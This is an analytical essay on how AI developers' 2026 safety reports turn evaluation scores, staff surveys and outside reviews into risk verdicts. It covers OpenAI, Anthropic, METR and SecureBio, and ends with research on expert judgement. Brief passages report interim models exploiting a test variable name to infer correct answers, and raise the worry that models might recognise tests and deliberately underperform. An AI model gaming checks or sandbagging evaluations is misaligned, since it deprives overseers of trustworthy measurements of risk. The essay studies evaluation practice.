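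The thresholds for the High tests are easier to understand than those for Critical because they compare the model with experts. Three are roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, based on samples of 36, 19 and 12 experts. The tacit-knowledge threshold is the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. However, beating an expert on a written test may not mean being able to help a novice in a laboratory.

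OpenAI had difficulty setting thresholds for the three new Critical tests. It used internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the virus evolution test, and called the resulting thresholds preliminary. In the protein test, the model predicts how mutations affect a well-studied human protein after seeing data on about half of them. OpenAI considers this more constrained than designing something new, so it treats a low score as a sign of limited ability. The reason for setting the point of concern at a score of 0.60 is less clear.

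The viral-vector test came closest to raising an alarm. The model predicted the packaging of 1,100 variants, which gives a standard error of about 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.072. Better prompting or further training might have closed the gap, which is why OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Changing the set of tests can alter a verdict without altering any score or threshold. OpenAI replaced two of its three Critical tests, a process it began before testing GPT-6 Astra. It reported the old tests one last time, with scores of 0% against a threshold of 30% and 11% against a threshold of 90%, so they would have led to the same verdict. In one of the old tests, some interim versions of the model had used the name of a variable in the test software to work out how many answers were correct.

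### Cybersecurity results without pass marks

For cybersecurity, OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra against a description of what a Critical model can do and gave no comparable list of pass marks. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, helps explain the verdict. It states that the GPT-5.6 models were not Critical because they could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in testing.

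GPT-6 Astra did so less than two months later. In one test, OpenAI's experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. It found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked the model to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, the model gained extra privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

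These two tests match the definition of Critical much more closely than the automated tests do. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in browser software, but OpenAI warned that the model may have learned about some of them in training. The expert-led tests were therefore probably decisive.

Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 attack challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI did not explain how it reconciled these findings with its own tests. It relied on the more alarming evidence, which was the cautious choice because a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards.

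### Labels in the GPT-6.2 report

OpenAI's November report on GPT-6.2 lists the tests used to assess a threshold and the informational tests under separate headings in all three areas of risk. In biology, the tests for High and Critical also have separate headings. The wording of the cybersecurity heading is more cautious. It says the tests are "used to inform the assessment" of Critical capabilities, which suggests that they contribute to a judgement without settling it.

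The labels show which results OpenAI considered relevant, but not which evaluations were decisive. A test can be one of four used for a verdict even if no plausible result on it would change that verdict.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get dangerous ideas out of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no safeguards. They used minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker with no specialised knowledge would. The experts found that the model struggled to combine known biological concepts into creative or novel threats.

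OpenAI described this exercise at the end of the biology section, with the informational assessments, so it probably did not count formally towards the verdict. But in its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had named creative ideation as one of the main obstacles to reaching Critical, and its four Critical tests for that model covered only biological design. A reader would learn more about whether GPT-6.2 Astra could invent a new threat from the two experts than from a test of protein mutations.

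Other exploratory tests had no threshold for concern. In one, GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, but OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be concerning. In another, the model predicted the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics, to see whether it could help researchers choose which hypotheses to test. Calling such tests informational is sensible, because a developer needs some experience with a test before it can set a threshold.

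A report can also reveal an evaluation's role indirectly. Before OpenAI staff could use GPT-6 Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to go through alignment evaluations that OpenAI called "blocking", which implies that a failure would have stopped this wider use. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how easily people could monitor the model when it worked as an agent. OpenAI released the model anyway, so it evidently did not require those results.

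OpenAI occasionally explains why a result did not matter. It simulated the release of GPT-5.6 Sol by having the model write new final replies to past conversations. The estimated share of replies with prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI judged that this did not materially change the overall risk, because the rate was still low and the model met its "safety bar". The explanation is useful, but it does not show how much higher the rate could have been without changing OpenAI's judgment.

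### Disqualifying weaknesses in the Opus 5.5 report

Unlike OpenAI, which gives counts, Anthropic gives reasons in its September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5. It classified the model below CB-2 largely because the model still had several of the four weaknesses found in Mythos 5.1, such as poor strategic judgement.

A model that regularly produced good new ideas and made few subtle mistakes could no longer stay below CB-2 on the same grounds. But Anthropic did not state whether one weakness would be enough to keep a model below the threshold, or whether several had to remain. If any one is enough, a model could improve greatly in three respects without changing the verdict, whereas if all are necessary, improvement in a single respect would overturn it.

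The reasons are also hard to connect to particular tests. The expert red-teaming is a likely candidate for the decisive evaluation, but nothing published shows how the experts' median rating or the automated scores relate to "poor strategic judgement". A reader can repeat OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra's eight scores with eight thresholds and get the same pattern of alarms, but two careful readers of the evidence on Opus 5.5 could disagree about whether a weakness was still serious.

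Anthropic's approach directly addresses the capability that matters. OpenAI's is easier to check but depends on proxies, such as predictions about a protein that is not itself a threat. A report that combined the two would name the ability the model lacks, the evaluation that showed this, and a result that would have shown the opposite.

xAI's November 2025 report on Grok 4.1 shows the limits of a rule that is easy to check. With reasoning switched on, the model lied in 49% of cases on MASK, just below the company's limit of 50%. Even with 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, so a repeat of the test could easily have put the model over the limit. MASK was therefore decisive under xAI's policy. A reader can reconstruct this verdict exactly and still have no idea why a model that lies almost half the time under pressure should be acceptable.

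### The precautionary rating of ChatGPT agent

When a developer classifies a model as a precaution, the decision can rest on less than definitive evidence that the model meets the threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry, a level it defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI stated that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

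OpenAI had already outlined plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold. When ChatGPT agent was ready, the company could therefore treat it as High without designing all the protections from scratch.

If a developer requires proof that a model is dangerous, its decision depends on evaluations that could show the model has the dangerous capability. Under a precautionary approach, the developer adopts safeguards unless it can rule the capability out, so the decision depends on evaluations that could do that. ChatGPT agent was rated under this second approach, so a convincing study showing that novices gained almost nothing from the system might have changed its rating, but one more alarming score would not have.

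This makes weighting less important in one sense, because the developer does not have to decide exactly how dangerous the model is. It also makes an error less harmful, as long as the safeguards work. The burden falls on legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions the system refuses.

The approach still needs a rule for when uncertainty calls for safeguards. Without one, a developer could cite uncertainty as a reason to add safeguards in one case and as a reason to release a model without them in another. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra provides part of such a rule, since three scores above their thresholds were enough for a High classification. OpenAI ruled out Critical capability because no test raised an alarm, although the tests covered only one of the obstacles it had identified.

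### SecureBio's test of refusals

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that an evaluation can change a product without changing the conclusion about its capabilities. SecureBio found that an early variant rarely refused dangerous requests when its external filters were off. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them.

The early variant refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas previous OpenAI models tested in the same way had refused all of them. The new model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then continued to help. SecureBio noted that this reduced the direct risk, but that someone might be able to apply the same methods to a harmful sequence.

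With the production safeguards on, an ordinary user would have seen a refusal either way. The change mattered because an attacker might get past the filters and OpenAI could switch them off for trusted users.

SecureBio used the same benchmark to measure capability. Without any biological safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. Overall, SecureBio found mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct increase. OpenAI therefore had little reason to change its High rating, though the refusal result was a clear reason to change the model.

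The refusal test probably determined which version OpenAI shipped, but not the model's High classification. A reader looking only for evaluations that could move a model across a capability threshold would therefore miss one of the most consequential tests.

The case is also unusually easy to follow because SecureBio published the dates, the original result and the result after the change. A developer that reported only the final figure of 100% would make the test look routine. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI, in its overview of GPT-6.2, mentions adjusting what the models refuse after seeing them become easier to jailbreak. It is unclear whether this was the same change.

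### Why strong scores should indicate safety

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a review of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main criticism was that the companies often reported that a model did well on dangerous-capability tests, then concluded that it was safe enough without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

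One of Stein-Perlman's examples was OpenAI's o3 model, which had matched or beaten experts on most of the biology tests in its report. OpenAI nevertheless described its models as only on the verge of being able to help novices create known threats. Stein-Perlman wanted to know how the company reached this conclusion and what results would have changed its mind. He found that Google DeepMind had published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic had mentioned thresholds for many of its tests on Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly hadn't explained what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion relied on.

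He also thought the companies had not tried hard enough to bring out their models' full abilities. This makes the missing explanation more serious, because if a score is already high and the true ability may be higher, the developer needs a good reason to believe the model is still safe.

Companies could reply that some of the explanation would be dangerous to publish. OpenAI withheld the details of the pandemic experts' exercise on GPT-6.2 Astra because, as Turner quotes it, specific findings could draw attention to harmful biological insights. This is a good reason to keep the experts' prompts and the model's answers secret, but a much weaker one for withholding the number of alarms needed for a verdict, from which an attacker would learn almost nothing about biology.

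A company that objects to fixed thresholds because they would give a false impression of precision could publish provisional ones, as OpenAI did for its new Critical tests. OpenAI expects to revise the methods and thresholds as it learns more, but readers can still see its reasoning. A company that says no single test matters much, because experts consider all the evidence together, may be right, but it could still explain which combination of results would have worried the experts.

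The 2026 reports address part of the criticism. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared its High test scores with those of human experts, explained where the thresholds came from and gave a verdict that fits the strong results. Once a developer rates a model High, it has to show that its safeguards work instead of explaining why strong scores are compatible with a lower rating, so more of the argument depends on tests like SecureBio's.

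The criticism still applies to the next threshold up, where OpenAI has to explain why GPT-6.2 Astra is not Critical in biology and Anthropic has to explain why Opus 5.5 has not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz doubted that the GPT-6.2 models deserved a Critical rating in biology but was "not so confident that they don't". He worried that a model might recognise the tests and deliberately do badly. In that case, a low score would need as much explanation as a high one.

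## Anthropic's 2026 verdicts on automated AI research

Anthropic assesses whether its models could automate research and development (R&D), including AI research. Such a model might make AI progress much faster and leave people less time to notice and manage the risks. Anthropic published its verdicts in its February and August 2026 risk reports. METR reviewed both with access to private evidence, so outsiders know more about these verdicts than about most others.

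### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

The February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. Anthropic concluded that the risk of one of them causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field was very low. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and so was not close to automating AI research. It used AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields because it understood that field best.

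Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy, so the company relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so staff who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as those who put it at 45%.

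Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they had meant, and reported that they had been forecasting "an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic concluded that none of the respondents believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

But one of the five had not directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. METR thought it would be more accurate to report that one participant had not directly answered, and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

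Anthropic had disclosed the five initial answers in the model's system card. It expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous in future. Its other evidence, some of which it shared privately with METR, included internal monitoring for signs that research was accelerating, examples of the model's mistakes, and the model's results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR considered this meaningful evidence of lower risk, but not enough by itself.

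The follow-up could make the model look less capable but not more so, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. If any of the other eleven had misread the question in a way that understated the risk, the follow-up would have missed it. METR also thought employees might feel more pressure to reassure in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed these five hard, although it received only summaries of the exchanges.

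The survey's wording may have had a similar effect. Its title referred to ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's policy that called for stronger safeguards, and respondents read in the first line that their answers would be a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it was reasonable to mention the survey's purpose, but thought this framing could lead respondents to understate what the model could do.

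### METR's review of the February report

METR began its official review on March 6 and sent Anthropic two versions on April 27. The original version assessed the report as it stood. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would correct its account of the missing answer and specify that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software. METR expected Anthropic to make such changes but recommended that readers use the original review.

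METR picked out five claims as the main supports of Anthropic's argument. The updated review rates them as follows:

| Claim | Rigour of the analysis | Information provided | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
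| The risk of a catastrophe from these models automating R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The same would be true if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident in the first claim, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not rated | Yes |

In the original review, METR also found a significant issue with the information provided, because Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

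METR accepted the first and third claims but not Anthropic's reasoning from one to the other, for two reasons. First, Anthropic had not argued explicitly that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this was likely but wanted evidence, such as comparisons between models and human experts in several fields. Second, AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. For example, models might write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction.

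METR also doubted that the staff could answer the survey's main question accurately. Its randomised trials of AI with software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical of estimates from people who had spent little time with the model and had to guess what better tools would allow it to do.

METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate. Based on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of its own evaluation results and because there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any risky field of science during months of public use.

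METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is severe enough that METR disagrees with a report's key conclusion. It rated no issues critical here because the outside evidence supported the conclusion, not because Anthropic's argument was sound. Without that evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information and rated some of the issues critical if Anthropic could not provide it.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted sensitive information, but it did neither. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

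### What could have changed the February verdict

The survey was probably the decisive evaluation for Anthropic. METR's account of the survey does not include a rule for combining the answers, so it is less clear how many people would have had to answer differently to change the verdict.

If Anthropic could rule out the capability only when all 16 respondents put the chance below 50%, any one of the five initial answers would have been enough to prevent it from doing so, and each would have had a degree of responsibility of 1/5. After four of the five people revised or clarified their answers, the verdict would have depended on how Anthropic treated the fifth. If Anthropic instead needed only a majority of the 16 to put the chance below 50%, it would have taken eight answers of 50% or higher to change the verdict. There were only five, so neither the follow-up nor the missing answer would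 have mattered. Anthropic's statement that "none" of the participants believed the model met the threshold fits the stricter rule better, but it does not prove that Anthropic used that rule.

Under either rule, the survey could not distinguish a very low risk from a moderate one. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior colleague, the result would have been the same as if they had all thought the chance was 1%. The question may be adequate for finding out whether staff think a model is more likely than not to fall short, but ruling out a capability requires much more confidence than that.

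METR suggested adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people give any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and a better description of how much access each respondent had to the model. Sample size matters even if everyone agrees, because if 16 people chosen at random all reject a view, up to 17% of their colleagues could still hold it, at 95% confidence.

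Evidence that emerged after the model's release was probably decisive for METR. METR could have rejected Anthropic's verdict if there had been a credible report that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field, or if the model had performed much better in METR's tests. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but METR's agreement in April does not show that Anthropic had enough evidence for it in February.

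### A threshold of twice the speed

By August, the main question was no longer whether a model could replace a junior researcher but how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases it as two conditions:

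1. Anthropic observes or expects that overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. This is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and had not seen METR's private evidence.

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14. The 186-page report covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on ai.rud.is. By then, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's production systems, Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).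 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two.

The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa also reports that METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

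The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers would not have learned from it that a 1.5% increase would have brought one indicator to the threshold. That margin is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the estimates METR later published.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because a developer sets an early warning threshold at a point it expects to reach before the danger becomes serious. An indicator can therefore decide one verdict but not another. For example, a rise from 1.97 to 2.03 could put Anthropic over the threshold while barely changing the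 probability of a catastrophe.

METR's review was part of a wider study of Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but it had not when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought the Trust should at least request one for the next report.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR published the wider study on the same day as its review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models for the study.

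Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how these relate to broader real-world ability.

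The main public evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen before and after October 2025. Its estimate depends heavily on the choice of method, and the other available figures vary even more:

| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period, or to work without AI |
|---|---|
| Leading indicator in the private August report, as Brinsa reports it | 1.97 |
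| Anthropic's capabilities index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |
| Staff's estimates of their own speed-up | About 12 |

The confidence interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. Brinsa explains that it does not cover the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Some reasonable analyses put Anthropic above the threshold of 2 and other analyses put it below, so the index cannot establish whether Anthropic has crossed it.

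Bot Mutiny reports that METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included other developers' models, and that METR had two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

Adding recent unreleased models also raised an estimate in an earlier Anthropic system card from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that capabilities had jumped once, with no lasting change in the rate of progress.

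The staff estimates came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. Respondents reported that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence, whereas Anthropic had used a staff survey as its main evidence in February.

A twelvefold speed-up for individual researchers is consistent with a doubling of overall progress, and Cotra estimates how the two might be related. Better algorithms and more training compute both contribute to progress. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms may have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and experiment compute does not increase, the output of the researchers' labour must rise by the square of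 the desired speed-up in algorithmic improvement, or about four to nine times.

Cotra then accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. This is close to what the staff reported, although her assumptions are uncertain and the polls were informal. Her calculation also shows why Anthropic's threshold needs to specify what must double, since doubling researchers' output would be a much smaller change than doubling overall progress.

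### The wording of the threshold

Cotra concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Earlier that week, Anthropic had stated in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The two positions differ partly over the data and partly over how to read the policy.

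The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been relatively slow for Anthropic. If the policy's baseline is 20% higher than the rate in that period, METR's estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 under the policy's definition.

The policy covers progress that Anthropic "expects" as well as progress it observes, so a confident enough forecast could put Anthropic over the threshold even if its current models were still at 1.9. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, but they are not public.

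The second condition requires judging what caused the acceleration. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

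In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's figure gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli argues that counting this extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

In one model he uses, software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour and C is research compute. Doubling both doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. So AI could double research labour without doubling progress, unless Anthropic also expanded its compute.

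Tadepalli's argument matters for the verdict only if compute that Anthropic buys because of AI counts as a separate cause. The policy, as Cotra paraphrases it, contrasts automation with growth in compute, which favours counting them separately, though one could reasonably attribute the whole increase to AI because Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the compute without it. Even if the two are counted separately, an AI share of just under half might be enough to make the acceleration "plausibly" due to AI. People who accept the same measurements could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

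The change from automation to acceleration made an even bigger difference. In observations dated September 23, METR was uncertain but thought Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research. If Anthropic had asked only about full automation, as it did in its February argument, it could still have reached a reassuring verdict. Under the July policy, it was close to the threshold or already over it. METR had warned in April that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it, and the July threshold covers this possibility.

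### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November documents, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the confidential details could help its competitors develop AI faster.

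Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the decision on X. According to Brinsa, McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious reason if the danger is that AI progress becomes too fast, since publishing the methods could make the problem worse. Withholding them also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot judge how much the redacted material would have helped competitors.

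METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the evidence METR could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information.

Readers can check the claim that progress has roughly doubled against the public analysis of the capabilities index, including the assumptions that change the answer. They are much less able to check the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, because METR's reasons for believing this are redacted, as Cotra points out. The second condition of Anthropic's threshold therefore depends largely on evidence the public cannot see. The public also cannot see the analysis behind METR's finding that no bottleneck seemed likely to prevent further acceleration,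 because Anthropic redacted it.

Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine them. But publication would have let outside experts look for mistakes, as Tadepalli did with the public figures. Without the redacted evidence, readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

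METR disclosed several facts that help readers decide how far to trust that judgement. Anthropic paid it nothing but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject.

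Anthropic also deserves credit for the access to internal data it gave METR, which METR called unprecedented and which exceeded METR's expectations. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full version, which would let people outside the company examine the evidence without giving it to competitors.

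In the spring, METR could check Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.6 against its own tests and months of public experience with the model. By November, the case for a lasting acceleration was harder for outsiders to check because it rested partly on models that Anthropic had not released, and the public had no comparable experience with them.

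## Why expert judgement hides its own weights

If Anthropic had published everything it showed METR, outsiders could have examined the evidence on AI acceleration but still would not have known how much each piece counted in Anthropic's verdict. In a holistic judgement, nobody writes those weights down. Even if the people who made the judgement try to supply the weights afterwards, they may get them wrong, because people do not always know what influenced them. A group's verdict also depends on how its members combine their views, so even accurate accounts from every member may not show which evaluation was decisive.

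### Inferring weights from decisions

Psychologists can estimate a person's weights from past decisions, a method they call policy capturing. It has four steps:

1. Collect many cases that the person has judged, such as loan applications.
2. Score each case on every cue that the person could have used, such as income or debt.
3. Use regression to find the weights that best reproduce the judgements.
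4. Ask the person how much each cue counted, and compare the answers with the fitted weights.

The usual equation is

judgement = b0 + b1 × x1 + ... + bn × xn + error

where x1 to xn are the cues, b1 to bn are their weights and b0 is a constant. For release decisions, the cases would be past models, the cues would be their evaluation results, and the judgements would be the panel's ratings of risk.

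*Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) studied two stockbrokers using analysis of variance, a close relative of regression. One of them, Broker A, chose 11 factors, such as dividend yield and the trend in profit margins, as the minimum he needed to recommend a stock. Slovic gave each factor two levels, such as high and low. All the combinations would have made 2^11 = 2,048 hypothetical companies, so he used a balanced selection of 128. The brokers rated each company on a nine-point scale, taking four to five minutes on average.

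Five of the 11 factors Broker A chose had no significant effect on his ratings by themselves, but four of those five had an effect in combination with others. For example, he preferred a high dividend yield when profit margins were falling and a low one when they were rising, so yield had almost no effect on average. An evaluation could likewise have little average weight in a panel's decisions and still be decisive for a particular model.

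The brokers thought their approaches were similar, but their ratings had a correlation of only 0.32. Slovic also asked each of them to divide 100 points among the factors according to their importance. When he measured importance by how far each factor moved the average rating, Broker A's answers were very close to the fitted weights and Broker B's were less accurate. When he used each factor's share of the variance instead, neither broker's answers matched well. Whether experts appear to know their own weights can therefore depend on the choice of statistic.

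*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) describes how researchers later applied policy capturing to auditors, admissions committees and the votes of US senators. Linear equations accounted for most of the predictable variation in these judgements. However, such equations fit this kind of data well even when their weights are far from the best ones, so a good fit does not show that a judge used the fitted weights.

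### What people know about their own weights

In 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed studies that compared stated weights with fitted ones, mostly for clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. They concluded that self-insight was poor and that the studies "all found serious discrepancies" between the two sets of weights. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, agreed but were more struck that almost all the studies found some correspondence. They attributed this correspondence to training. Clinicians learn how much each symptom should count, so they could give roughly accurate weights before seeing any cases.

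Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly have influenced them, not by observing their own thinking. In one experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Members of a safety panel would probably be just as surprised to learn that the order of a presentation had affected their verdict.

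In another experiment, students estimated how participants had behaved in three studies, and some students first learned how one of them had behaved. This information strongly affected the estimates for some studies and had no effect for others, but the students reported relying on it moderately every time. If panel members did the same, they would describe an evaluation as moderately important whether it had decided the verdict or made no difference.

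Nisbett and Bellows ran the most detailed experiment. Women read an application for a counselling job in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had superb grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each fact had affected each rating. A separate group, who had not read the application, guessed what the effects would be.

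| Rating | Correlation between reported and actual effects |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 |
| Liking | −0.31 |

The women who only guessed were about as accurate as those who had made the ratings. For intelligence, their guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. This suggests that both groups relied on common knowledge, which is accurate about how people judge intelligence but not about how they decide whom they like.

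These results are weaker than they look. Each correlation is based on only five facts, so the 95% confidence interval around −0.31 runs from roughly −0.94 to 0.79. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had mostly chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much more self-insight. In three studies, each with 300 participants, people made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between people's stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 in the film study. When Morris and colleagues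 asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44.

Other participants tried to infer someone else's weights from that person's choices, with a bonus for accuracy. On average, their estimates correlated with those weights at only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The people who made the choices therefore seemed to know something that an observer could not infer, contrary to Nisbett and Wilson's view.

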